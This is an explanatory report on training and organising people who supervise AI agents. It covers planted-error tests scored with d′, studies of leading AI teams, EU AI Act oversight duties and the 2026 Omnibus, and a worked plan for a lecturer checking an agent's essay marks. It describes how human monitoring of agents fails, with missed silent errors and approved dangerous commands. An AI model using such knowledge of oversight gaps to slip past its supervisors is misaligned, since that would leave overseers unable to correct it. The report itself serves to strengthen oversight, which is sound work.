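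People who had experienced failures in training checked significantly more, but they still didn't check everything. The researchers concluded that this kind of training reduces complacency but doesn't necessarily remove it. Participants who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked least. However, the group was small, and the simulation gave people a fixed set of readings to consult, whereas a lecturer checking an agent's marks has to decide what to look at.

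Teaching people about an AI system's limits may not be enough to help them spot its mistakes. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned high-school students to a control group or to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and its proper use. The students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They accepted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and reading the text made no significant difference to this rate, but students who had read it rejected more of the correct suggestions.

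The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but both fit the idea that people learn more from encountering an error than from being told that errors exist. The improvement after feedback in *Looks Fine to Me* also fits this idea, although that study had no comparison group. None of these studies followed people long enough to show whether the benefit lasts for months, and none tested training in limiting an agent's access or recovering from its mistakes.

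### Testing with planted errors

To find out whether a supervisor would notice an agent's mistakes, somebody has to give them work that contains known errors and record what they do with it. A quiz can show only whether they know that agents make mistakes.

The most useful errors for testing a supervisor are ones the agent has actually made. A colleague could collect them from earlier batches and put them into otherwise correct work. Invented mistakes, such as a mark of 580 out of 100, tend to be too obvious. The test should include plenty of correct work, some errors that the supervisor can find in seconds, such as a wrong penalty, and some that she can find only by reading an essay.

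The supervisor shouldn't know how many errors the essays contain, because if she knew that half of the essays had errors, she would search much harder than she does in a normal week. For each essay, she records whether she would accept it, what is wrong with it if anything, and how confident she is. Asking what is wrong guards against lucky guesses, and the confidence ratings show how well calibrated she is. She then repairs the errors she found. If she never suspects a certain type of error, she needs to see examples of it, but if she notices it and repairs it badly, she needs practice at repairing it.

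The test should run in a separate copy of the records, because a test error forgotten in live work would harm a student as much as a real one. If a colleague plants errors in live work instead, they must list every error and confirm that each is gone before the lecturer releases any marks.

### Scoring the test

Two numbers come out of such a test. The hit rate is the share of bad work that the supervisor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good work that she flags by mistake. Neither means much alone, since anyone can raise their hit rate by flagging more of everything. A measure called d′ ("d prime"), from signal detection theory, combines them:

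d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Someone who flags 70% of the bad work and 70% of the good work scores 0, because their flags don't distinguish bad work from good.

Suppose Ana flags 90% of bad work and 40% of good work, while Ben flags 60% of bad work and 4% of good work.

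- **Ana:** z(90%) − z(40%) = 1.28 + 0.25 ≈ 1.5
- **Ben:** z(60%) − z(4%) = 0.25 + 1.75 = 2.0

Ben misses four times as many errors because he needs more evidence before he flags anything, but he is better at telling good work from bad. By the same measure, the programmers who judged AI-written assertions in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment score only about 0.6.

The supervisor who is better at telling correct work from incorrect work isn't always the better choice. Suppose 20 of 200 essays have wrong marks, and someone spends 15 minutes re-marking each flagged essay and always gets the mark right.

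| | Wrong marks missed | Essays flagged | Hours of re-marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 90 | 22.5 |
| Ben | 8 | 19 | 4.8 |
| Ben, if he flags more readily | 2 | 60 | 15 |

Using Ana instead of Ben takes nearly 18 more hours and catches six more errors, or about three hours per extra error. If missing an error is worse than spending three more hours, Ana is the better choice. Keeping Ben and asking him to flag more readily would be better still. The last row assumes that his d′ stays at 2.0 while his hit rate rises to 90%, which would raise his false-alarm rate to about 24%. He would then miss no more errors than Ana, with a third less re-marking.

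How readily he should flag depends on the cost of a miss. Re-marking an essay is worthwhile when the chance that its mark is wrong, multiplied by the cost of missing the error, is greater than the cost of re-marking. He should therefore flag an essay when

chance of error > cost of re-marking / cost of a miss

If a missed error wastes an hour, the supervisor should flag any essay he thinks has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. If it wastes fifty hours, he should flag anything with more than a 0.5% chance, which in practice may mean nearly all of them. He can't choose a sensible threshold from d′ alone, and telling him to "be more careful" isn't useful unless he knows how much time a mistake would waste.

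Training can change either d′ or the threshold, so an employer should report both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. A course that frightens people into flagging everything will raise the hit rate, and will look successful if nobody counts false alarms. The students who read about ChatGPT had an even worse result, because they rejected more correct suggestions without rejecting significantly more wrong ones.

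Small tests also give very uncertain scores. With 20 bad and 50 good pieces of work, Ana's and Ben's scores each have a margin of error of more than 0.8 either way, so telling them apart reliably would take at least six times as many pieces. A perfect hit rate makes d′ infinite, and the usual fix is to add half a hit and one extra trial, so that 20 out of 20 counts as 20.5 out of 21. For one lecturer, the list of errors she missed is probably more useful than her score. Scores are more useful for comparing groups, for instance to see whether a course worked.

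### Leading a team of AI agents

A planted-error test measures how well a supervisor checks work, but a supervisor also has to get useful work out of agents. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) tested whether people who lead AI agents well also lead humans well.

Each of 249 leaders solved puzzles with six teams of three people and six teams of three AI agents running on GPT-4o. A typical puzzle was to identify a rare fish and the virus infecting it. Each team member had clues that the others lacked, and the followers could talk only to the leader. The leader had to draw out the clues, manage the time and say how likely each answer was. Because the researchers assigned leaders to the human teams at random, a leader whose teams kept doing well had probably caused some of that success.

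Leaders who did well with AI agents also tended to do well with people. The correlation was 0.67, or 0.81 after correction for measurement error (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.88). Some of this could be because people who are good at puzzles do well in any team, but the corrected correlation was still 0.69 after allowing for hard skills, including how well leaders solved similar puzzles alone.

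Successful leaders in both settings scored higher on fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems), on recognising emotions in faces, and on a task about assigning workers to jobs. Gender, age, ethnicity and education made no difference. Good leaders also asked more questions, had more back-and-forth with their teams and said "we" and "us" more often, but they didn't write more words. In the AI test, each of these habits explained only 2% to 3% of the variation between leaders. Nobody tested whether teaching people to ask more questions would make them better leaders.

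Positive language was more clearly associated with success in human teams than in AI teams. People who overestimated their own performance were more eager to lead AI agents (a correlation of 0.29), so an employer that relies on volunteers may get overconfident supervisors.

The study offers little evidence about checking work. The clues were reliable, though some were irrelevant, so leaders had to find and combine information rather than notice that an agent had made something up. The agents couldn't change a file or send an email, and nobody had to stop them or repair damage. A leader could score very well and still accept a wrong late penalty. Weidmann and colleagues note that they haven't yet compared scores with leadership in real workplaces.

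The method could still be useful for testing supervisors. The AI version cost $23 per participant, compared with $114 for the human version, and ran without researchers present. In a variant, one agent could report a false clue that the leader can expose by asking another agent. That would test how well the leader draws out information and checks it in the same session.

### Management skill or subject knowledge

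Webb (2026), in *As we enter age of agentic AI everyone becomes a manager*, argues for teaching management to students. He is director of AI at Jisc, which provides digital services to UK colleges and universities. He argues that junior staff will direct agents from their first day, before they can learn to delegate by watching experienced colleagues. They therefore need to learn in college how to set a clear goal, decide what not to delegate and notice when work is going off course. He adds that many organisations are bad at setting goals, and that an agent may take a vague goal at face value.

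The leadership experiment gives this view some support, since part of the skill of leading agents seems to apply to leading people too. But the strongest predictor of a leader's overall success was how well they solved the same kind of puzzle alone. Subject knowledge appears to matter even more for checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced programmers repaired far more silent errors than beginners did, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

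Management skill and subject knowledge mostly help at different points. A good manager with no knowledge of history could write a clear brief for marking history essays, set a sensible cap on the first batch and notice that the agent had stopped responding, but she couldn't tell whether an essay deserved a mark of 58. Webb counts knowing when to step in as a delegation skill, but often only someone who knows the subject can see that the work has gone wrong.

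For most jobs, teaching a subject expert to delegate is probably better than putting a general manager in charge of an agent whose work she can't judge, because people can learn to write a brief in days but need years to learn to assess the work. This advantage is smaller if the result is easy to test, as with a table that a script can check, or if the supervisor can call on an expert. Experts still need training, since a lecturer who knows her subject thoroughly can still give an agent her full login to the records system.

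### Skills tied to today's tools

The Department of Labor warns that new AI tools appear every few months and old ones become obsolete just as quickly. It therefore recommends short training modules that a provider can replace one at a time. Anthropic says its course aims to teach skills that remain relevant as the technology changes. Under either approach, learning the menus of one product seems a poor use of training time.

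Claude Code shows how quickly habits can become outdated. A developer who learned in early 2026 to read every approval prompt would have found that by autumn a classifier made most of those decisions by default. Her practice in reading prompts would be less useful, but she would still need to recognise a destructive command.

Knowing a particular tool has some value. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that people who had used Claude for longer were more likely to get successful responses. The company thinks these users have developed better habits, but people who got poor results may also have stopped using it. The finding also doesn't show whether experienced users are better at recognising an unsuccessful response.

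Supervisors also need some tool-specific knowledge for safety. A supervisor who knows she should cut off an agent's access still has to know which button does it. It may be best to teach these details last, shortly before she uses the tool, and again when the product changes. Lessons about permissions, evidence and half-finished actions can come earlier because they apply to any agent. Prompting tricks are probably the least worth teaching, since they may stop working with the next model and the supervisor can look them up.

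### A training sequence for the lecturer

The lecturer already knows how to mark, so her training can focus on the agent. A colleague prepares a test copy of the records with last year's essays, marks that two people have agreed on, and invented student names. The times below are estimates and exclude the colleague's preparation time.

| Session | What the lecturer does | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First test | Checks 12 essays marked by the agent and 40 lines of its table, some with planted errors | 3.5 |
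| 2. Practice with failures | Goes through the errors she missed, then looks for new ones | 2 |
| 3. Brief and limits | Writes the brief, sets up the agent's account and tests its limits | 1.5 |
| 4. Stopping and repairing | Halts a run that has gone wrong and puts the records right | 1.5 |
| 5. Second test | Repeats the first test with different essays and errors | 3.5 |

She takes the first test before any training so that she can tell later what the training changed. Suppose she finds a mark that is 15 too high and a paragraph of feedback from another essay, but misses two wrong penalties. Suppose she also rejects one correct mark because the essay made an unusual argument.

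In the second session, her colleague shows her the two penalties and asks what would have revealed them. She sorts the table by penalty, compares it with the deadline and sees both at once. Then she gets another 20 lines with different faults, including an extension the agent ignored and a total that doesn't add up. Some sets contain no errors, so that she doesn't learn to expect one every time, and her colleague doesn't tell her which sets those are.

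She writes the brief in the third session. Before the agent gets it, the colleague reads it and tries to find a way to follow all its rules and still do the wrong thing. He notices that she has given the late penalty but not whether it can take a mark below zero. She also asks the agent to email an invented student and to change a mark on another course. Both attempts should fail, and if either succeeds, she has to fix the agent's access.

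In the fourth session, she practises what the frameworks leave out. The agent starts marking 30 essays in the test copy, with permission to enter final marks and send messages to dummy accounts. At some point her colleague replaces the policy page with the old version. She has to notice the change, disable the account and work out which essays the agent has finished, half finished or not started. Then she corrects the marks and drafts a message to the affected students. Her colleague checks her list against the change history. If she restarted the agent without finding the half-finished essay, she repeats the exercise with a different fault.

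The second test shows whether she now catches the kinds of error she missed before. She should catch every penalty error, because the check takes seconds and a miss could affect many students. She can't expect to catch every error in marks, because even experienced markers disagree about them. If she still misses large errors in marks, she should keep marking by hand and use the agent only to draft feedback.

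The five sessions take 12 hours. Her marking procedure saved 14 hours on 200 essays, so once her colleague's time is included, the training probably won't save more time than it takes until the second year. A department could reduce the time needed by sharing one set of test essays among all its lecturers.

She then marks a first live batch of 20. Her colleague plants two errors in the draft column beforehand and removes them afterwards. Three months later she takes a third version of the test, without revising for it. If the college has 40 lecturers to train, it could train 20 of them first, chosen at random, and then give all 40 the same test before the others start. Comparing the two groups' hit rates and false-alarm rates would show whether the course works. Testing the first group again before next year's essays would show whether they remember what they learned.

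## Authority, responsibility and the law

Suppose the lecturer finishes her training and catches every wrong penalty in the second test. She could still supervise badly if only the IT office can stop the agent, if she has one hour to check 200 essays, or if her head of department complains whenever results are late. Besides skill, a supervisor needs information, time, and the power to stop the system without being punished for it. Most of these can come only from her employer.

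### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat oversight as a way to reduce risk and conclude that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person meets four conditions.

| Condition | Meaning | How the lecturer could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change what the system does, or the effects of what it does | The agent enters final marks, and she can't disable its account |
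| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation and her options | Her table shows totals but no submission times |
| Self-control | She can choose a course of action and carry it out | She has to check all 200 marks late at night, when she can't concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests | She mainly wants the marking finished before her holiday |

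Some controls only appear to give a person power. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. A "query this mark" button would be a pseudo-option if nobody read the queries. Delaying everyone's results by a week is a real option, though an unattractive one.

Skill helps a supervisor meet the conditions, so it isn't counted as one of them. A lecturer who knows the subject is more likely to recognise a wrong mark, and one who has practised with the controls will use them faster. But practice can't help her if the college hasn't given her any controls.

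The conditions are more useful for identifying what oversight lacks than for predicting how well it will work. Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much knowledge or power is enough, so if the lecturer misses a wrong penalty, someone can say afterwards that her epistemic access was insufficient. The college still has to plant errors to find out how many she misses.

Employers can also weaken good intentions without meaning to. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after overriding a system may accept its output when they can't easily explain their doubts. If the lecturer has to justify every mark she changes but none that she accepts, accepting is less work. The college could correct this by also asking her to justify a few randomly chosen marks that she accepted.

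Penalties for false alarms have a similar effect. Suppose stopping the agent wastes two hours and letting it send a batch of wrong marks wastes fifty. By the same rule as for flagging essays, she should stop it whenever she thinks the chance of a bad batch is above 4%. At 4%, 24 out of 25 stops will turn out to be unnecessary. A manager who holds those 24 against her is penalising good decisions, and she may start waiting until she is nearly certain the batch is bad.

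### What the EU AI Act requires

Suppose the lecturer's college is in Ireland, where the EU AI Act applies. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* defines a deployer as any person or body using an AI system "under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. The college is most likely the deployer here, since the lecturer does her marking as its employee.

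The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems intended "to evaluate learning outcomes" (quoted in Media and Learning, 2026). The European Commission explains that such systems can shape a person's education and career, and so their ability to earn a living.

Article 14 is about how providers design high-risk systems. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

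- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

Most of this list concerns causal power and epistemic access. The item on automation bias requires only awareness, which may not help much. The students who read about ChatGPT's limits before solving puzzles accepted about as many wrong suggestions as those who hadn't. Article 14 also requires two people to confirm some biometric identification results before anyone acts on them, but it has no such rule for failing marks.

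Article 26(2), quoted in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support." This comes closest to the point that skill isn't enough, since it would be hard to argue that a lecturer who can't stop the agent has the necessary authority. "Support" could reasonably include time, but the Article sets no minimum. It also doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches.

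Article 26 would also require the college to monitor the system, suspend it if the college had reason to think it presented a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and tell students that it was using AI to help decide their marks. The college would have to keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits their purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for essays marked in November, because the logs could be gone by the time the exam board met in June. The college should therefore keep them until the last appeal is over.

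### How the Omnibus changed the Act

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It weakened the AI Act's Article 4 duty to train staff, which applies to AI systems in general, not only high-risk ones.

The original wording, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to the Omnibus, the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

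Training is still compulsory. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the new duty as an obligation of means, so an employer has to make an effort but doesn't have to achieve a particular result. A college that offered a sensible course would probably comply even if some lecturers learned little from it.

The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which include Articles 14 and 26.

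| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy under Article 4 | 2 February 2025, with the new wording from 27 July 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including grading | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems covered by EU product law (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The last row matters because different rules apply to older systems. If a grading system is on the market or in use before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk duties apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Two colleges could therefore use the same old grading system under different rules if only one counts as a public authority.

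General-purpose agents also create difficulty because whether a system is high-risk depends on the intended purpose set by its provider, and the maker of the lecturer's agent may never have offered it for grading. Under Article 25, an organisation that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose can legally become its provider and take on much heavier duties. The original provider must then supply information and technical help, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A college should check the agent's terms of use for such a clause before letting anyone use the agent for marking.

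### Singapore and Germany

Singapore's government has written guidance specifically for agents. MDDI, the country's digital ministry, announced the framework on 22 January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which emphasised that humans are ultimately accountable. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assessing and limiting risks beforehand, making humans meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling end users to act responsibly.

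The framework covers measures that Article 14 doesn't mention. According to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new model AI governance framework for agentic AI*, organisations should choose suitable tasks for agents and limit their autonomy and their access to tools and data. They should also define significant checkpoints where a person must approve the next step. The lecturer's second brief does much of this, with a separate account, a draft column and a pause after 20 essays. Approval should be limited to significant checkpoints because people who have to approve everything soon stop reading what they approve.

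Compliance with Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but organisations are still legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. The framework applies to any organisation deploying agents in Singapore, including agents bought from another company. The EU's high-risk duties depend instead on the system's purpose. Singapore's framework would cover an agent that sent 200 students the wrong exam date, but the EU's high-risk list probably would not.

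*AI literacy*, published by Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), says that Article 4 of the EU Act doesn't require employers to provide standardised courses, obtain outside certificates or appoint an AI officer. It recommends basic training on AI, then training on the systems the organisation uses, then training for particular roles. It also advises employers to keep records, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. So although the Omnibus relaxed Article 4, an employer with untrained staff may still be found in breach of that duty after an accident. Attendance records would show that the employer had made an effort, but not that anyone could spot a wrong mark.

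### Green's objection

Ben Green, who ran the 2019 pretrial experiment with Chen, objects that rules on human oversight assume abilities that people lack. He argues that such rules can make things worse, because an organisation can defend a flawed system by pointing to the person watching it. Sterz and colleagues report that he analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found little evidence that people and algorithms can reliably make better decisions together than either would alone. He and other critics also find it ironic that organisations often adopt a system because they expect it to outperform human experts, then ask those same experts to correct it.

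Much of the evidence on agents supports him. A law can require a person to be present, but that person may still fail to fix errors or allow dangerous commands. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* repaired only 39% of silent errors, and Anthropic's testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful. They cite studies in which operators caught a system's errors, and designs that give people a more manageable job. In one design, the system proposes a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, the system goes ahead with it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, people and system together were more accurate when people could choose only from the set. A grading agent could offer "upper second or first" and leave the decision to the lecturer. She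 would still need to read the essay, and the design doesn't help when the system proposes a single answer that is wrong.

Green would require an institution to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. Articles 14 and 26 don't require this evidence, but a college could collect it by planting marking errors and measuring how many its lecturers catch. If they catch 60% of serious errors, the college should assume that they will miss the other 40% when it decides whether to use the agent.

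### The moral crumple zone

Human oversight can also misplace blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the reputations of the system and the organisation behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

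Suppose the college gives the lecturer a table of 200 marks, without submission times, and one hour to approve them, or 18 seconds each. Twenty-three students get the wrong penalty, and the college's inquiry finds that she approved every mark. This finding explains very little, since she couldn't have recognised the errors from the table.

The four conditions help to show what is wrong with blaming her. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. She lacked epistemic access to the penalties, so on this view she wasn't responsible for missing them, though the manager who set the one-hour limit may well have been. But if she had chosen the table herself, or given the agent her own login against the college's advice, she would be responsible for that choice. Sterz and colleagues also warn against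 treating their definition as a legal one, so a court could reach a different conclusion.

People in this position may not feel responsible either. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they had known less and had less to do with the crash than those with a choice. That reaction seems reasonable, but it is bad for safety if an organisation relies on an overseer who thinks nothing they do makes a difference. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that overseers are more likely to want to do the job well if the work is satisfying and they can see that it matters.

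### Why keep a responsible person

There are three good reasons not to let the system decide alone, even if people often miss errors and then take the blame.

People need to be able to contest a decision. A student who thinks her essay was given the wrong mark needs somebody who can read it, give reasons and change the mark. A second agent could reread the essay, but if it made the same kind of mistake, she would have nobody left to ask.

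Another is local knowledge. Sterz and colleagues mention the hope that people judge unusual cases better than AI systems do. The lecturer may know that the college's submission site was down on the evening of the deadline, which would explain why so many essays were late. The agent could apply the penalty correctly and still treat those students unfairly.

The remaining reason is accountability. An agent can't lose its job, apologise or feel an obligation to the students. A named person has a reason to find out what went wrong and stop it happening again. Sterz and colleagues note that feeling accountable may make overseers more attentive, but can also make them more stressed and less willing to override the system.

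These reasons support having someone make the decision and answer for it, but they don't show that this person will catch the agent's errors. Green is therefore right that a human overseer doesn't make a system safe, but having one still makes sense. The college can make the lecturer responsible for releasing the marks and rely on access limits, scripts and sampling to find most of the mistakes.

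### Tool, intern or teammate

What people call an agent may affect how closely they supervise it. In *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, Ferrazzi and Smith (2026) draw on their research as consultants to describe five ways people think of agents.

| People treat the agent as | They expect to | The risk |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | Give a narrow command and check the output | Too little supervision once the agent acts more freely |
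| An intern | Explain the context, inspect closely and extend its duties gradually | Wasting time on work it already does reliably |
| A service provider | Agree on results and limits, then leave the method to it | Losing sight of what it is doing |
| A teammate | Work together and exchange feedback | Assuming it knows the organisation or shares responsibility |
| An expert | Ask for advice | Not questioning its conclusions |

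None of these is right for every task. The lecturer might treat the same agent as a tool when it adds up marks and as an intern when it assesses arguments.

Ferrazzi and Smith also cite research by Emma Wiles of Boston University, which found that people caught 18% fewer errors when told the work came from an "AI employee" instead of a chatbot. Ferrazzi and Smith give no sample size or margin of error, so the exact figure deserves some caution. They conclude that companies should keep the word "teammate" and set clearer standards for supervision. Dropping the word would be simpler, at least in instructions to reviewers, who don't need it to check the work.

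The label also matters for responsibility. Ferrazzi and Smith report that in a 2025 survey, 76% of executives saw agentic AI more as a coworker than as a tool. An agent can't share the blame for a mistake as a human coworker can, so a team that counts it as a member may end up with work that nobody is responsible for.

### Dividing up the work

Mitchell and colleagues observe that users bear almost all the burden of overseeing agents, although developers and employers should share it. They recommend assigning oversight to people who have the expertise to judge the work and do not benefit when it is approved. Sterz and colleagues describe the same conflict in hiring, where a manager who wants the best candidates may also have to watch for unfairness in the system that ranks them. The lecturer has this conflict too, as both user and overseer.

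A small department can't separate every role, but it can divide the work on the 200 essays like this:

| Responsibility | Person | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the agent's permissions | Manager of the records system | The lecturer might widen its access to save time |
| Writing the brief, reviewing and releasing marks | Lecturer | She knows the subject and the students |
| Re-marking the random sample | A colleague | He gains nothing from an early release |
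| Stopping the agent | Any of them, or the IT staff on duty | Waiting for one person lets errors spread |
| Restarting it | Lecturer and records manager together | Both the brief and the access may need fixing |
| Hearing complaints | A marker who hasn't seen the original mark | The lecturer would be judging her own decision |
| Answering for the whole arrangement | Head of department | She controls the staffing and the deadlines |

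Each responsibility needs a named person and a substitute for when that person is away, but several people should be able to stop the system without asking. The college should record every stop and the reason for it, but shouldn't count an unnecessary stop against the person who made it. If a complaint reveals an error, the person handling the complaint has to tell the lecturer and the records manager.

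The head of department also has to include this work in staff workloads. The earlier estimate for marking the 200 essays with the agent was 36 hours. If the colleague takes over the random sample, the lecturer needs 23.5 of those hours and the colleague needs 12.5. Suppose the head assumes that the agent does the marking, and allows the lecturer 15 hours and the colleague none. Even if the colleague still marks his 20 calibration essays as a favour, the lecturer's share of the calibration takes 13 of her 15 hours. She then has time to re-mark only eight of the 30 borderline essays, and nobody reads the random sample.

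The department would still have human oversight on paper, because a trained lecturer would approve every mark. To keep that oversight from being only a formality, the head should set the hours for checking before the term starts, include time for complaints, and compare the planned hours with those people actually spend. If checking takes longer than planned, she should allow more time or give the agent fewer essays.
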